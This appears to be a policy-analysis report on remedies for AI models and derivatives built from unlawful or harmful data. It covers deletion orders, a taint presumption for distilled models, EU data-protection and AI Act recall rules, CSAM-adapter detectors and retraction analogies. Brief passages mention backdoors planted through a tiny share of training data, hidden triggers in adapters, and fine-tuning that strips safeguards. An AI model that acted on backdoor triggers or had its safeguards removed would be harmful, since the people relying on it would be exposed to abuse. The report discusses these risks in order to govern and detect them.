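Lee distinguishes two remedies that people call by the same name. In one, the wrong was in collecting the training data, and deletion is meant to take away the benefit. In the other, using the model harms people, and deletion works more like a product recall. The first depends on who benefited, and the second on which model is doing the harm. The Rite Aid order fits neither remedy well, because Rite Aid had bought the system from outside and the order covered any model derived from the company's images, whether or not that model had misidentified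 anybody.

The OkCupid case shows how an order to delete models can harm a company that was not accused. The FTC accused OkCupid, which had broken its promise to users, but Clarifai had the models and would have borne the loss if ordered to delete them. OkCupid would have lost nothing directly. Clarifai had at least asked for the photos, so a hospital or shop that had licensed one of the models in good faith would have a much stronger complaint.

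Protecting innocent companies can also hurt victims. If an innocent buyer could always keep a model, a developer could sell copies before a case reached court, leaving victims with no remedy against the people using those copies. The buyer's innocence is a good reason to give it time to switch, or to make the developer compensate it, but it doesn't reduce the harm to someone whose face the model can recognise. Lee concludes that a remedy should match the harm and take account of its effects along the whole supply chain, and that courts need more options than deletion.

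### A presumption of taint

Mukherjee and Chang's proposal would make it easier to act against derivatives. They worry about "copyright laundering", in which a developer trains one model on protected works, filters its output and uses that output to train another. After a few rounds, the latest model may still draw heavily on the original works without producing anything similar enough to prove copying. The author then has almost no evidence, since the developer holds the training records.

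They borrow the "fruit of the poisonous tree" principle from American criminal procedure, under which courts exclude evidence that the police found through an illegal search. Their version is a rebuttable presumption that applies only after a court has found that the training of an earlier model infringed copyright and that fair use did not excuse it. As an example of such a finding, they cite a 2025 case in which Ross Intelligence had copied summaries from Westlaw, a legal research service, to build a competing tool.

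The author must then show that the later model is "principally derived" from the infringing one. A later model qualifies if it started from the infringing model's weights, learned from it by distillation or came from a merge that included it. It also qualifies if a material portion of its training data is the infringing model's output, but Mukherjee and Chang give no percentage. If only one component of a large model was derived this way, only that component is tainted.

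Once the author has shown this, the later model's developer must respond in one of two ways:

- **Clean lineage.** The developer produces records of the datasets, licences and earlier versions behind the model, which show that it has an independent and lawful origin.
- **Purged taint.** The developer retrains the model from scratch on lawful data, or proves through independent audits that unlearning has removed the earlier model's influence.

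At a minimum, the developer would have to produce evidence. Mukherjee and Chang would prefer courts to make it prove its case on the balance of probabilities. Under American patent law, a manufacturer that uses a secret process may already have to prove that it didn't use a patented method.

If the developer fails, the court can disable the tainted component, bar the model for as long as lawful development would have taken, or order royalties or a payment from the profits. It reserves destruction for exceptional cases, such as wilful and continued infringement or taint that nobody can remove.

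#### Whether developers could meet it

A large company with good records could satisfy the presumption far more easily than a small one without them. Most models on Hugging Face have no documented parent, so many makers would struggle to produce a full history even if they had done nothing wrong. The proposal applies only to commercial deployment, which would spare most hobbyists. Mukherjee and Chang also expect standard tools and certified datasets to reduce the cost for small firms.

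Many unlearning methods only suppress what a model has learned, so unlearning is a less promising defence than it looks. A careful court would probably reject most current claims that unlearning has succeeded, leaving an expensive rebuild as the alternative.

Comparing weights doesn't detect distillation, the method most useful for laundering, so an author would need access to the developer's records before the presumption applied. Mukherjee and Chang propose that courts require these records at the start of a case, under a confidentiality order, and appoint a neutral expert if the records don't settle the matter.

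#### Lemley's warning and the reply

Mark Lemley, a law professor, warned in *The Fruit of the Poisonous Tree in IP Law* (2017) that a strict rule of this kind could punish valuable later products that do not themselves infringe. US courts have allowed software companies to copy a rival's program to study it and write a compatible one, and have allowed Google to scan whole books for a search index. A rule that condemned everything built from a copy could have blocked both the compatible programs and the search index.

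Lemley proposed asking three things before extending liability to a later product: the infringer's state of mind, how easily the owner could have detected and stopped the original infringement, and how much the later product added of its own. Mukherjee and Chang reply that these questions stop working when models train other models, because intentions are spread over many people and automated steps, nobody can detect the protected works in the output of a model late in the chain, and estimates of what each source contributed are highly speculative. They would instead ask about lineage once and give the developer a chance to rebut.

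The reply is strongest on detection, because successful laundering leaves no recognisable copies to wait for. It is weaker on state of mind, because emails and dates can often show whether a company knew that a court had ruled against the model it was about to distil. The proposal was meant to avoid the question of contribution, but a court would still have to judge how much one model depends on another to decide whether it is "principally derived" from it.

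Mukherjee and Chang protect uses like Google's index, since initial copying that is fair use never triggers the presumption. But if the first developer infringed, a later developer's use of the model cannot excuse the infringement, however useful it is. They accept this result because otherwise a single worthy product at the end of a chain could excuse every step before it. They also argue that cutting off an illicit supply can encourage a lawful one, as when licensed music streaming grew after courts ruled against the file-sharing service Napster. Lemley's concern still applies to a later developer who did not know that the earlier model was unlawful, and for that developer the choice of remedy matters more than the presumption.

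### One model with a tiny unlawful share

Suppose a developer trains a language model on 13 trillion tokens, including 100 pirated novels of 100,000 words each. The novels come to about 13 million tokens, or one millionth of the training data. The model is worth $10 billion. A second company, unaware of the piracy, trains a smaller student model mainly on the first model's output. A court then rules that the first developer's use of the novels infringed copyright.

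If every token contributed equally, the novels would account for $10,000 of the model's value. At the Anthropic settlement's rate of $3,000 a book, the developer would pay $300,000, while deleting the model would cost it $10 billion. The table applies each view to these invented facts.

| View | The developer's model | The second company's student |
|---|---|---|
| The FTC's usual wording | Delete it | Outside the order; at most, the developer must ask for deletion |
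| Wilf-Townsend's test | Keep it and pay, unless the developer acted knowingly or the harm can't be stopped another way | Keep it; the maker's ignorance strengthens the case |
| Lee's approach | Delete it only if that addresses the harm at an acceptable cost to others | The maker's innocence counts against deletion |
| Mukherjee and Chang's presumption | Ordinary copyright remedies | Presumed tainted; a royalty is more likely than destruction |
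| Lemley's three questions | Ordinary copyright remedies | Probably keep it, since the novels contributed almost nothing |

The FTC's wording leads to the harshest result for the first model and almost none for the second, which is hard to defend on any theory of harm. Mukherjee and Chang's presumption covers the student. The tiny share doesn't help the student's maker avoid it, because the student depends heavily on the first model, even though that model hardly depends on the novels. The share would matter only when the court chose a remedy.

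A test showing that the student model can't repeat a line of the novels wouldn't clear it either. Mukherjee and Chang would let technical tests support the records but not replace them. Since distillation transfers little memorised text, many student models would pass such a test and still be tainted. This approach is consistent if the wrong is profiting from unlawful training, but if the novelists' complaint is that models recite their books, it penalises student models that don't.

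Deterrence complicates the case for keeping the first model. If the developer had to pay only the $10,000 that the novels were worth to it, piracy would carry almost no risk. One standard answer is to raise the penalty as the chance of detection falls. If one case in ten is detected, the penalty should be about $100,000. The settlement rate is already three times that. A developer that knowingly built its business on stolen books might deserve a much higher penalty, but ignoring the share of unlawful data would punish an honest mistake just as severely.

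A small share of the training data can also do great damage when the flag concerns something other than copyright. The documents that planted a backdoor in Souly and colleagues' largest model were a similarly tiny share of its training data. Nobody would keep using a sabotaged model because the attacker's text had added little to its value. A test based only on the value of the data cannot account for this harm, but Wilf-Townsend's hardship step can, as can the earlier comparison, which weighs harm separately from the loss of a useful model.

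The proportionality view is hardest to defend when there are many claimants. If a million authors each own one-millionth of the training data, and the developer took all of it unlawfully, a court hearing their claims one at a time would find every share too small to justify deletion, and the developer would keep a model built entirely from unlawful copies. Wilf-Townsend proposes combining such claims in a class action so that the court weighs the total. This works only if the authors can find out that the developer used their books, which again depends on records that the developer holds.

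## European rules on models built from unlawful data

Suppose an online shop gives a developer a million customers' emails, and the developer trains a chatbot on them without any legal ground. A bank then uses the chatbot to answer its customers' questions. European Union (EU) law doesn't automatically make the chatbot or the bank's use of it unlawful. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), each organisation that decides why and how to use personal data is responsible for its own use. The outcome therefore depends on whether the model still contains anything from the emails and on what the bank checked before using it.

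The main guidance is *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities. The Board issued it after Ireland's authority asked what happens to a model if its developer processed personal data unlawfully to build it. The opinion covers only developers who lacked a legal ground, not other breaches such as failing to tell people about the training. It also doesn't analyse the stricter rules for sensitive data such as health records.

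### Whether the breach carries over

If the developer runs the chatbot itself and the model retains personal data, the unlawful training can make running the chatbot unlawful too, but a regulator has to decide this case by case. An order to delete the emails would stop the developer from using them in the model. Without such an order, the developer still needs a legal ground for both training and running the chatbot. Companies often rely on legitimate interest, which means showing that their reasons outweigh the effect on the people concerned. The unlawful training counts against the developer in that assessment, partly because customers may not expect anyone to use their emails this way.

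If the bank runs a model that retains personal data, the regulator assesses both organisations. The developer is responsible for the training, and the bank has to show that it checked the model appropriately before using it. The bank should have asked where the data came from, including whether it was leaked, and whether a regulator or court had already found a breach. The check should be more thorough if running the model puts the people in the training data at greater risk. After a public ruling against the developer, the bank could hardly claim not to have known. Safeguards that the bank can't remove, such as a filter on the model's output, can count in the bank's favour.

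The law firm Alston & Bird warns in *EU Regulators Outline GDPR Requirements for AI Web Scraping* that companies that skip this check can face enforcement themselves. But the check will often find no record of the training data. Jewitt and colleagues found a named training dataset for only about a quarter of the models they traced on Hugging Face. The EDPB doesn't explain whether a company should refuse a model without such records. If regulators accept a search that finds nothing as sufficient, developers will benefit from disclosing little.

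A supplier's assurance is weak evidence that it has complied with data protection law. The EU's AI Act will require suppliers of high-risk AI systems to declare their compliance, and the EDPB would let regulators consider the declaration without treating it as proof. Few buyers will have such a declaration soon, since the rules have been delayed. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that the EU has postponed them until December 2027 for certain high-risk systems and until August 2028 for those built into regulated products.

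A developer's unlawful use of personal data to train a model doesn't make later use of the model unlawful if the developer has made the model anonymous, so that nobody can realistically get personal data out of it. The GDPR then doesn't apply to the model, whoever runs it, although a company using it, such as a bank, still needs a legal ground for using what its customers type. The regulator can still penalise the developer for the original training. In principle it could also order the developer to erase the model, but that would be hard to justify if the model no longer contains anybody's data.

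The French data protection authority is stricter about datasets. CNIL's *AI and GDPR* (2025) allows developers to reuse many databases, including those found online, if the data was collected lawfully. A developer therefore can't train on a dataset it knows is unlawful, but a company may be able to use an anonymous model that someone else has already trained on it.

### Proving that a model is anonymous

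A model counts as anonymous only if the chance of getting personal data out of it, whether from its weights or its answers, is insignificant for every person in the training data. A regulator considers every method that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. Some models don't meet this standard because of what they are designed to do, such as one fine-tuned to imitate a particular person's voice.

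Regulators have disagreed about whether language models contain personal data. *EDPB weighs in on key questions on personal data in AI models*, by Jameson, Kowalczuk-Pakula and colleagues, contrasts the EDPB's opinion with a July 2024 paper in which Hamburg's data protection authority argued that large language models don't store personal data and that people's rights over their data therefore don't apply to the models themselves. The EDPB's view fits the evidence better. Liu and colleagues got models to reproduce runs of more than 460 words from books, and a model that can do that could presumably store an email too.

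To support a claim of anonymity, a developer can show how it chose and cleaned the data, how it trained the model, and how the model withstood known attacks. Passing a test is evidence of resistance only to the attacks it covers, and regulators may expect tougher tests for a public model than for one that only employees can use. If the records don't satisfy the regulator, it can find that the developer has failed its duty to demonstrate compliance. In effect, a model trained on personal data is presumed to still contain some unless the developer shows otherwise.

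It is hard to rebut. If the developer picks 1,000 of the million customers at random and fails to make the chatbot reveal their emails, the method might still work for up to 0.3 per cent of customers, or about 3,000 people, by the usual 95 per cent standard. Testing all million would settle the question only for that method. Experiments by Liu and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning can also bring out memorised text that earlier tests missed. Anyone with a model's weights can fine-tune it, so a regulator should count fine-tuning among the likely methods for any openly released model.

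A successful defence may not last either. In *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft for public consultation, the EDPB says that data can become personal again as techniques for identifying people improve, and that whoever holds the data then becomes responsible for it. It expects AI agents to make identification quicker and cheaper. CNIL advises developers who can't rule out that a model has memorised someone's data to tell that person so, which is honest but far from proof that the model is anonymous.

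#### Comparing models trained with and without a person

The draft guidelines describe a clearer test for whether a model's guess about somebody relies on their data. Suppose the chatbot guesses that a customer, Alice, lives in Lyon. The developer trains a second version without Alice's emails. If the second version makes the same guess, the guess probably came from general patterns, such as where the shop has most of its customers. If the guess disappears, the original relied on her emails. Repeating this for every customer would mean training a million extra models.

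Differential privacy avoids this problem by guaranteeing in advance that the two versions would behave almost alike. The EDPB cites it as an example of an effective technique. But a developer has to build it into the training, so it can't make an existing model anonymous.

#### Anonymous for one company but not another

Malta's data protection authority notes in *EDPB sheds light on anonymisation and web scraping for generative AI* (2026) that the draft also takes account of *EDPS v SRB*, a September 2025 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice. Under the ruling, the same information can be personal data for one organisation and anonymous for another. A bank that can only send questions to the chatbot through a filtered service might therefore have no realistic way to identify anybody, while the developer, who has access to the weights, does have one.

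This distinction is much less useful for models that anyone can download. If an organisation is likely to pass information to someone who may be able to identify people from it, the EDPB would treat that information as personal data for both the organisation and the recipient. Licence terms that forbid users to extract data don't change this much, because the draft treats contracts only as a supplement to technical protection. Anonymity is therefore harder to claim for open models than for closed services, although most people who make derivatives start from open models.

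### What a regulator can order

A regulator that finds a breach can fine the developer or temporarily limit the use of the data, which is the nearest equivalent to quarantine. It can also order the developer to erase the unlawful part of the dataset. If that is impossible, the regulator can order the erasure of the whole dataset, the model or both, if the order is proportionate. The EDPB lists four factors to consider: the risk to people, the gravity of the breach, the technical and financial feasibility of the measure, and the volume of personal data. The regulator can also consider what the developer could do to remedy the breach, such as retraining the model.

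These factors could lead to very different orders for the emails. If the emails were a tiny part of a general model's training data, mostly concerned late deliveries and never appeared in its answers, the regulator might order the developer to delete them from the dataset and leave them out of the next version. If the developer had trained a small model on the emails alone and it gave out customers' home addresses, erasing the model would be easy to justify. Under the FTC's usual wording, the developer would have to delete both models. European regulators can consider the share of unlawful data without treating it as decisive, so they can also act on a small amount of very harmful data.

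The sequence is less useful for models than for datasets. The EDPB acknowledges in *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), also a draft, that developers can't easily delete personal data from a trained model. If sensitive data appears in a model's answers, the EDPB expects the developer to block it at once, for example with a stronger filter, and to consider unlearning in the longer term. Privacy World's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026) welcomes the EDPB's acknowledgement but objects that its demands don't always take this difficulty into account.

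The opinion leaves so much discretion that results may differ between countries. Jameson and colleagues counted 16 uses of "case by case" and 161 of "may" or "might" in it. Italian law also forbids the use of data processed in breach of data protection rules, so Italy's authority may have less discretion to spare a model that retains such data.

The rules may also change. The consultation on web scraping closed on 30 October 2026. The EU has already amended the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus reform package, but proposed changes affecting personal data in AI training were apparently still pending in November, when Lawgent's *Douwe Korff om träningsdata till AI och EU-rätten* (2026) introduced a paper on what they would do.

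### Passing deletions along the chain

Article 19 of the GDPR requires an organisation that erases, corrects or restricts personal data to notify everyone to whom it has disclosed the data. The duty can apply when a developer has supplied a model that contains the data, so the developer of the chatbot might have to notify the bank. Once notified, the bank could no longer claim that it didn't know about the change, although the notice itself wouldn't delete anything.

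The duty doesn't apply where notification is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. A company with three business customers can hardly rely on this exception, but someone whose dataset has had a million anonymous downloads probably can. In guidance dated July 2024, CNIL expects organisations to take account of the available technology and its cost. It recommends that they log downloads or, especially in the riskiest cases, provide access through an interface that software can query. A publisher that could have kept such records cheaply would have a weak excuse for not knowing its users. Record-keeping has to start before a dataset or model is flagged, because nobody can reconstruct a list of past downloaders.

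Even a complete list of recipients covers only people who got the data directly from the publisher. CNIL therefore suggests that dataset licences require users to carry out deletions and honour objections too. If each user imposes the same term on the next, it can cover the whole chain, including people unknown to the original publisher. This still depends on everyone passing the notice on, and most derivatives of AI datasets already omit the copyright notices of the datasets they were built from.

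#### Retraining and new versions

If a model contains personal data and the developer still has the training data, CNIL prefers that the developer delete the person's records and retrain the model. The developer should consider this unless it would place a disproportionate burden on the business. Whether the burden is disproportionate depends mostly on how sensitive the data is and what harm its disclosure could do. The developer can handle several requests together in one round of retraining. The GDPR normally allows a month to respond to a request, and two more if requests are complex or numerous.

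Three months is very little time to retrain a large model. In its 2025 statement, CNIL accepts that cost or technical impossibility can sometimes justify refusing a request, and says it may allow flexible timelines where the person's right must prevail. A developer that deleted its training data after use can't retrain without it, even though early deletion is otherwise good for privacy. CNIL also advises developers to leave some time between assembling a dataset and training on it. This is much cheaper than retraining, because people can object before training starts.

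After retraining, the developer should give users the new version and, if necessary, require them by contract to use only regularly updated versions. This is practical for a company with paying customers, but for an open model the requirement would be as hard to enforce as the similar term in the Stable Diffusion licence.

New versions of a model also create work for people who have built on the old one. If a parent model had 300 adapters and a new version every three months, the adapters' makers would have to retrain them a total of 1,200 times a year. Complete fine-tuned models would keep working, but they would also keep whatever they inherited from the old parent. A developer can reduce this work by grouping deletion requests into fewer, larger updates, although people then wait longer for their data to be removed.

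### Withdrawal and recall under the AI Act

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to have a general-purpose model restricted, withdrawn or recalled, whether or not personal data is involved. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can also fine providers up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million. Its AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). On 11 September, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman said that it could recall models "in extreme cases" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

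The Commission can request a recall where it is "necessary and appropriate", presumably because a provider has neglected its duties or a model poses a serious risk across the EU. Unlawful training data is not in itself a ground for recall. However, providers must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content, so a company that hid its use of a pirate library could in principle face withdrawal. The European Commission's *Article 92* lets the Commission appoint independent experts and demand access to a model, including its source code. Before requesting a measure, the AI Office can hold a structured dialogue in which the provider of a model with systemic risk may offer commitments to reduce that risk.

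According to Springlex's *Article 93 Power to request measures*, the rules cover models supplied in the course of a commercial activity, even if they are free of charge. A hobbyist's upload probably falls outside them.

#### Modified versions

Article 93 allows the Commission to make requests to "providers" about "the model" and doesn't mention modified versions. On the most natural reading, a recall covers what the original provider supplies, not what others have made from it. The Commission might argue that a quantised copy is still the same model, but that argument is weaker for a heavily fine-tuned copy.

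The Commission could act against a modified version under Article 93 only if it treated the person who modified it as a provider. Its July 2025 guidelines set an indicative threshold for this of more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Even the unusually heavy further training that turned Llama 2 into Llemma would only just exceed that threshold, and only if one organisation had done all of it. Adapters and ordinary fine-tuned models fall far below it.

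The computing threshold spares hobbyists a burden that would make little sense for most of them. But computing power is a poor measure of danger, since a little fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards. If the Commission recalled a dangerous open model, most of its derivatives could stay online, including some more dangerous than the original, because their makers would not count as providers, whom the Commission can ask to withdraw a model.

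Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has banned AI systems that generate CSAM or sexually explicit content without the consent of the person shown, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai (2026). The ban concerns what a system produces, so it could cover a derivative such as an explicit fine-tuned version of Stable Diffusion even if nobody ever flagged the original model. Enforcement may be uneven because the AI Office shares the work with national authorities. By March 2026, only eight member states had told the Commission who their contact point for AI Act enforcement would be.

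## Testing derivatives one by one

In the United States and several other places, trying to generate CSAM is illegal, even to test whether a model can do it. This makes a ban on such output hard to enforce, so Civitai still depends on users and outside bodies to report harmful models. Two methods published in 2026 examine the adapter itself without generating images.

### Judging an adapter without making an image

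An image generator such as Stable Diffusion starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a picture appears. Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation without Generation*, attach an adapter to its parent model, feed in noise without any text prompt, and record the activations in a few layers over 30 steps. They never convert the result into an image. Averaging the records gives each adapter a signature:

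signature = average activations over all noise samples and all steps

A simple classifier then learns to tell apart the signatures of harmless, pornographic and abuse adapters. For the main test, the researchers collected about 1,000 public adapters from Civitai. Organisations legally authorised to hold abuse adapters gave the researchers access to 18 for Stable Diffusion 1.5, 34 for its successor, SDXL, and 74 for the newer FLUX.1-dev.

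The classifier caught every abuse adapter. It wrongly flagged under 1 per cent of the harmless adapters for the two Stable Diffusion models and 4.21 per cent for FLUX. It also flagged about 2 to 4 per cent of the pornographic adapters, although some of these may have been trained on abuse images.

With so few abuse adapters, a perfect score doesn't show that the miss rate is close to zero. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, the true miss rate could be as high as 15 per cent for Stable Diffusion 1.5, 8 per cent for SDXL and 4 per cent for FLUX. Suriyakumar and colleagues don't claim near-perfect detection in real use.

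False alarms would be the bigger practical problem. Suppose a host receives 100,000 adapters, of which 100 are abuse adapters, and the test catches all 100 but wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. Only about one flag in eleven would be correct, and if the host removed every flagged adapter automatically, it would accuse nearly a thousand innocent makers of a serious crime. It would be better to quarantine flagged adapters while a trained reviewer checks the description, the sample pictures and the maker's other uploads, although the reviewer can't settle a doubtful case by generating an image.

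The method tests one adapter at a time for direct training on abuse images. It doesn't assess complete models, so a clean result for an adapter is little evidence about the parent model, which may be able to combine pornography and children without any adapter.

#### Reading the weights alone

Researchers at the AI Security Institute do without running the model. Africa, Heine and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights*, start from the grid BA that a LoRA adapter adds to a layer. In a simplified account, an adapter that has learned one subject pushes the layer's output in one direction whenever the input calls for that subject:

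change in output ≈ strength × match between input and cue × direction

Singular value decomposition, a standard calculation, recovers the main direction from BA. Joining the directions from several layers gives a fingerprint of what the adapter has learned to draw.

Africa and colleagues trained 957 harmless adapters in seven categories, including birds, textures and faces, and used no abuse adapters. They trained the 300 face adapters on computer-generated pictures of children, youths or adults. The fingerprint sorted these adapters by age almost perfectly, scoring 0.993 on a measure where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The age detector made no confident mistakes on 627 adapters unrelated to age, which is consistent with a true rate of such mistakes of up to about 0.5 per cent.

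The detector also worked on adapters that hid their subjects' age behind a secret trigger. Its score fell to 0.83 overall but stayed at 0.96 for children. The detector didn't need the trigger, but its makers had to know to look for age.

This detector recognises children, and drawing children is usually innocent, so an adapter for illustrating picture books would presumably score high. A useful screen would have to recognise children and sexual content together, and nobody has shown that detectors trained on harmless examples can do this. Africa and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't guarantee success on real abuse adapters.

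The two methods could work together. On the seven harmless categories, the fingerprint scored 0.976, the noise method scored 0.986, and the two combined scored up to 0.995. The fingerprint needs no graphics processor, so a host could calculate it for every upload. The noise method takes much more computation. It ran 512 samples for each Stable Diffusion adapter, about as much work as generating 512 pictures, and Civitai has reported hundreds of thousands of new adapters in a single month. Fewer samples may be enough, since four per adapter caught all 74 abuse adapters for FLUX.

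Both methods need a separate detector for each parent model, and the records of which parent an image adapter came from are unusually good. In a survey of 63,288 image adapters on one large platform, Africa and colleagues could identify the parent's model family for 98.1 per cent. Only 21 per cent came with a detailed training record, so a host usually knows which model family an adapter works with but not what data it was trained on.

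### Retiring data by retraining without it

Testing whether a derivative is hazardous doesn't measure how much its users would lose without it. *FORTE* (Arun, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest measures that kind of loss when it retires data that its recommendation models no longer need. The data are "features", pieces of information that a model uses to rank pictures, such as how well a picture's text matches a search. Pinterest retires features to save money, and none is suspected of harm.

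1. Software scrambles or blanks one feature at a time in test data and checks whether the model's predictions get worse.
2. It does the same to whole groups of features that seemed dispensable.
3. Engineers retrain the model without the most promising groups.
4. Some users get the retrained model for several weeks while others keep the old one.
5. Staff review the results before the smaller model replaces the old one.

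Pinterest tests groups because one feature can stand in for another. For 189 groups of features, the changes in accuracy from scrambling each separately added up to about twice the change that Arun and colleagues measured when they scrambled them all together. Mirrors of a withdrawn model pose the same difficulty, because each looks dispensable while the others are still online.

The live test was also necessary. Pinterest's engineers retrained three versions of a search model that used 111 features, removing 32 features from one, 48 from another and 59 from the third. All three passed every offline check, but with real users the version missing 59 features made one of the secondary measures worse, so Pinterest launched the version missing 48. In another model, removing eight features cut the number of trainable weights by 29.9 per cent and saved hundreds of thousands of dollars a year.

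When no model uses a feature any longer, Pinterest can retire it in four stages:

- **Loading:** models can no longer load the feature.
- **Datasets:** nobody can read it in the dataset or in the datasets downstream.
- **Ingestion:** new training and test data leave it out.
- **Logging:** Pinterest stops recording it.

Pinterest staff audit the process as it runs because restoring a feature can be expensive. The first two stages should be easy to reverse, since the data still exist. After the last stage, no one can recover data that Pinterest did not record.

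Pinterest thus reassesses each model before applying a blanket block to the downstream datasets. It can work in this order because an unused feature does no harm in the meantime. A host dealing with a dangerous dataset would have to block first and test afterwards.

The host would also lack most of what makes the procedure work. Pinterest owns the models, keeps a live record of which features each one uses, and can retrain them, but even it can run only a few live tests at a time. Averages can also hide losses. The search model serves people in more than 45 languages, but the researchers compared only American users with everyone else, and Arun and colleagues warn that harm to smaller groups could go unnoticed. Retraining a model without a withdrawn dataset could likewise harm speakers of one language without anyone noticing.

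### "Not affected" statements in software

Software suppliers already publish the results of case-by-case checks. When someone finds a flaw in a component, the supplier of a product that contains it can issue a Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX) statement on whether the flaw affects that product. According to *VEX one page summary*, from the US government agency NTIA, a flaw in a component often can't be exploited in the finished product, and the statement saves customers from having to check for themselves.

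*Minimum Requirements for Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX)* (2023), from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, sets out four statuses a product can have for a given vulnerability: affected, not affected, fixed and under investigation. A supplier that chooses "not affected" must explain why, for example that the product leaves out the flawed code or never runs it. The statement must name a responsible person or organisation, which can be a third party. There is no default status, so a product without a statement can't be assumed to be safe or unsafe.

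For *VEX-Bench*, Shi, Tsien and colleagues (2026) had experts judge 75 cases in which a popular open-source project used a component with a known flaw. In 70.7 per cent of cases, the flaw didn't affect the project, usually because the project had no way to reach the flawed code. Blocking every project with a flawed component would therefore have been wrong about seven times in ten. The cases came from changes developers had made in response to a flaw, so the share may differ elsewhere.

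Each case took an expert about 30 minutes, so 10,000 derivatives would take 5,000 hours, or roughly three years of one person's work. Shi and colleagues also gave the cases to AI agents. Claude Opus 4.6 judged 88.4 per cent correctly at about $0.60 a case, and GPT-5.5 judged 89.3 per cent correctly at $1.08, so 10,000 cases would cost between $6,000 and $11,000. However, GPT-5.5 missed about 27 per cent of the affected projects, against 12 per cent for Claude. Claude would therefore be the better choice for a severe hazard under the earlier cost comparison, although the difference is uncertain because only 22 projects were affected.

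Automatic tools do much worse. Churakova, Ekstedt and Schmid (2025), in *Vexed by VEX Tools*, ran seven of them on the same 48 packaged programs. Individual tools reported between 191 and 18,680 flaws, and even the two most similar tools shared only 69 per cent of their combined findings, mainly because the tools use different databases of flaws. *Vulnerability-Affected Versions Identification* (2025) covers 1,128 known flaws, and no tool in it was more than 45 per cent accurate at identifying which versions of a program a flaw affects.

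The format would still suit AI datasets. The maker of a subset could declare it "not affected" because it contains none of the flagged images, and give the date of the check. The format would be harder to apply to models. Memorised text that a model never repeats is the closest equivalent to code that never runs, but fine-tuning can cause the text to reappear, so a statement about one model couldn't cover its derivatives.

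### Recalculating medical evidence

Medicine offers a larger test of reassessment. A meta-analysis pools the results of several clinical trials and gives more weight to the more precise ones:

pooled result = sum of (weight × result) / sum of weights

If a journal retracts one of the trials, anyone with the numbers can drop it from both sums and recalculate. Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025) did this for 3,902 meta-analyses in *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem*, as part of the VITALITY project.

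| Change after dropping retracted trials | Share of meta-analyses |
|---|---|
| The effect changed direction | 8.4% |
| The result gained or lost statistical significance | 16.0% |
| Either of these | 20.6% |
| Both of these | 3.9% |
| The size of the effect changed by more than half | 15.7% |

One meta-analysis pooled four trials comparing two fertility drugs, letrozole and clomiphene. Women taking letrozole appeared to develop 0.40 fewer mature follicles on average than women taking clomiphene, with a wide margin of error. Without the one trial that had been retracted, they developed 0.20 more, with a narrow margin. A Canadian guideline had drawn on the review that contained this meta-analysis.

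About four in five meta-analyses kept both their direction and their significance, so withdrawing all of them would have removed far more than necessary, but leaving them all in place would have kept hundreds of unsound results in use. A small sample would have been a poor guide to the right policy. *The relationship between methodological quality and the use of retracted publications* describes an earlier study that found no significant change and another in which more than half of 22 meta-analyses changed.

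The recalculation was possible because the source of the problem was a named trial, each meta-analysis listed its trials with their results, and leaving one out took only arithmetic. Extracting the figures still took sixty trained volunteers, and the team excluded 193 other meta-analyses because it couldn't reproduce their original results, often for lack of complete data.

A subset of a flagged image dataset meets the same conditions if its maker kept a list of its contents. A language model rarely meets them, and the only exact way to recalculate it is to train it again. Two models in the Kaggle audit might have been trained on different data, but nobody can remove the invented patients from a table without knowing which ones they are.

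Makers may never reassess their derivatives, even when doing so is easy. According to *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine*, only 5 per cent of systematic reviews were corrected after a retraction. Xu and colleagues found 157 guideline documents that used reviews with conclusions seriously distorted by retracted trials. A host that leaves derivatives up until their makers reassess them should expect similarly few reassessments unless it sets a deadline and quarantines derivatives whose makers miss it.

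### Who pays, and what to test first

In software, the supplier usually decides whether a check is worth the expense. CISA's *When to Issue a VEX* (2023) calls this a business decision for most suppliers and possibly a more personal one for independent open-source developers. Most makers of AI derivatives are more like the independent developers. They have no customers asking for a statement, and many would rather abandon a project than pay to have it tested.

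Who pays should therefore depend on the kind of test. Hosts should pay for automated screening, because they have every file and can use one detector on all adapters for the same parent. The publisher of a flagged dataset can pay for a tool that everyone else uses cheaply, as LAION did when it released a cleaned list that owners of old subsets could compare with their own. Retraining is so expensive that only companies that earn money from the model should have to do it. For abuse imagery, charities and public bodies have to contribute as well, since few others are allowed to handle the material. *New method aims to keep kids safe from illegal AI-generated content* (Zewe, 2026) also mentions auditors as possible users of the noise method.

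A maker who pays for a test has an interest in passing it. VEX requires a named author for each statement, which at least makes somebody answerable for a false one. A host could also repeat a random sample of the tests.

With thousands of derivatives and a limited budget, a host could rank them like this:

priority = users × chance of hazard × harm per user × share of hazards the test catches / cost of the test

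Two hypothetical derivatives have the same potential harm per user and require the same test. One has 100,000 users and a 1 per cent chance of carrying the hazard, and the other has 500 users and a 50 per cent chance. The first has four times the priority for testing, but the second is so likely to be hazardous that the host might reasonably withdraw it without testing it.

Ranking derivatives by number of users works well when use is concentrated. For DukeMTMC, reviewing two derived datasets would have covered nearly all the later use that Peng and colleagues found. This ranking works badly for abuse adapters, which may have only a handful of users, each of whom can do severe harm. For these adapters, the likelihood of hazard should matter more than popularity.

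For some hazards, the share of flagged material can also help a host decide what to check first. In the VITALITY study, the odds that an effect would change direction were 2.6 times as high for meta-analyses of 10 trials as for those of 20 or more. By the same logic, a host worried about bad labels should check a collection pooled from three datasets before one pooled from fifty. It shouldn't use this rule for backdoors, because a tiny share of the data can be enough to plant one.

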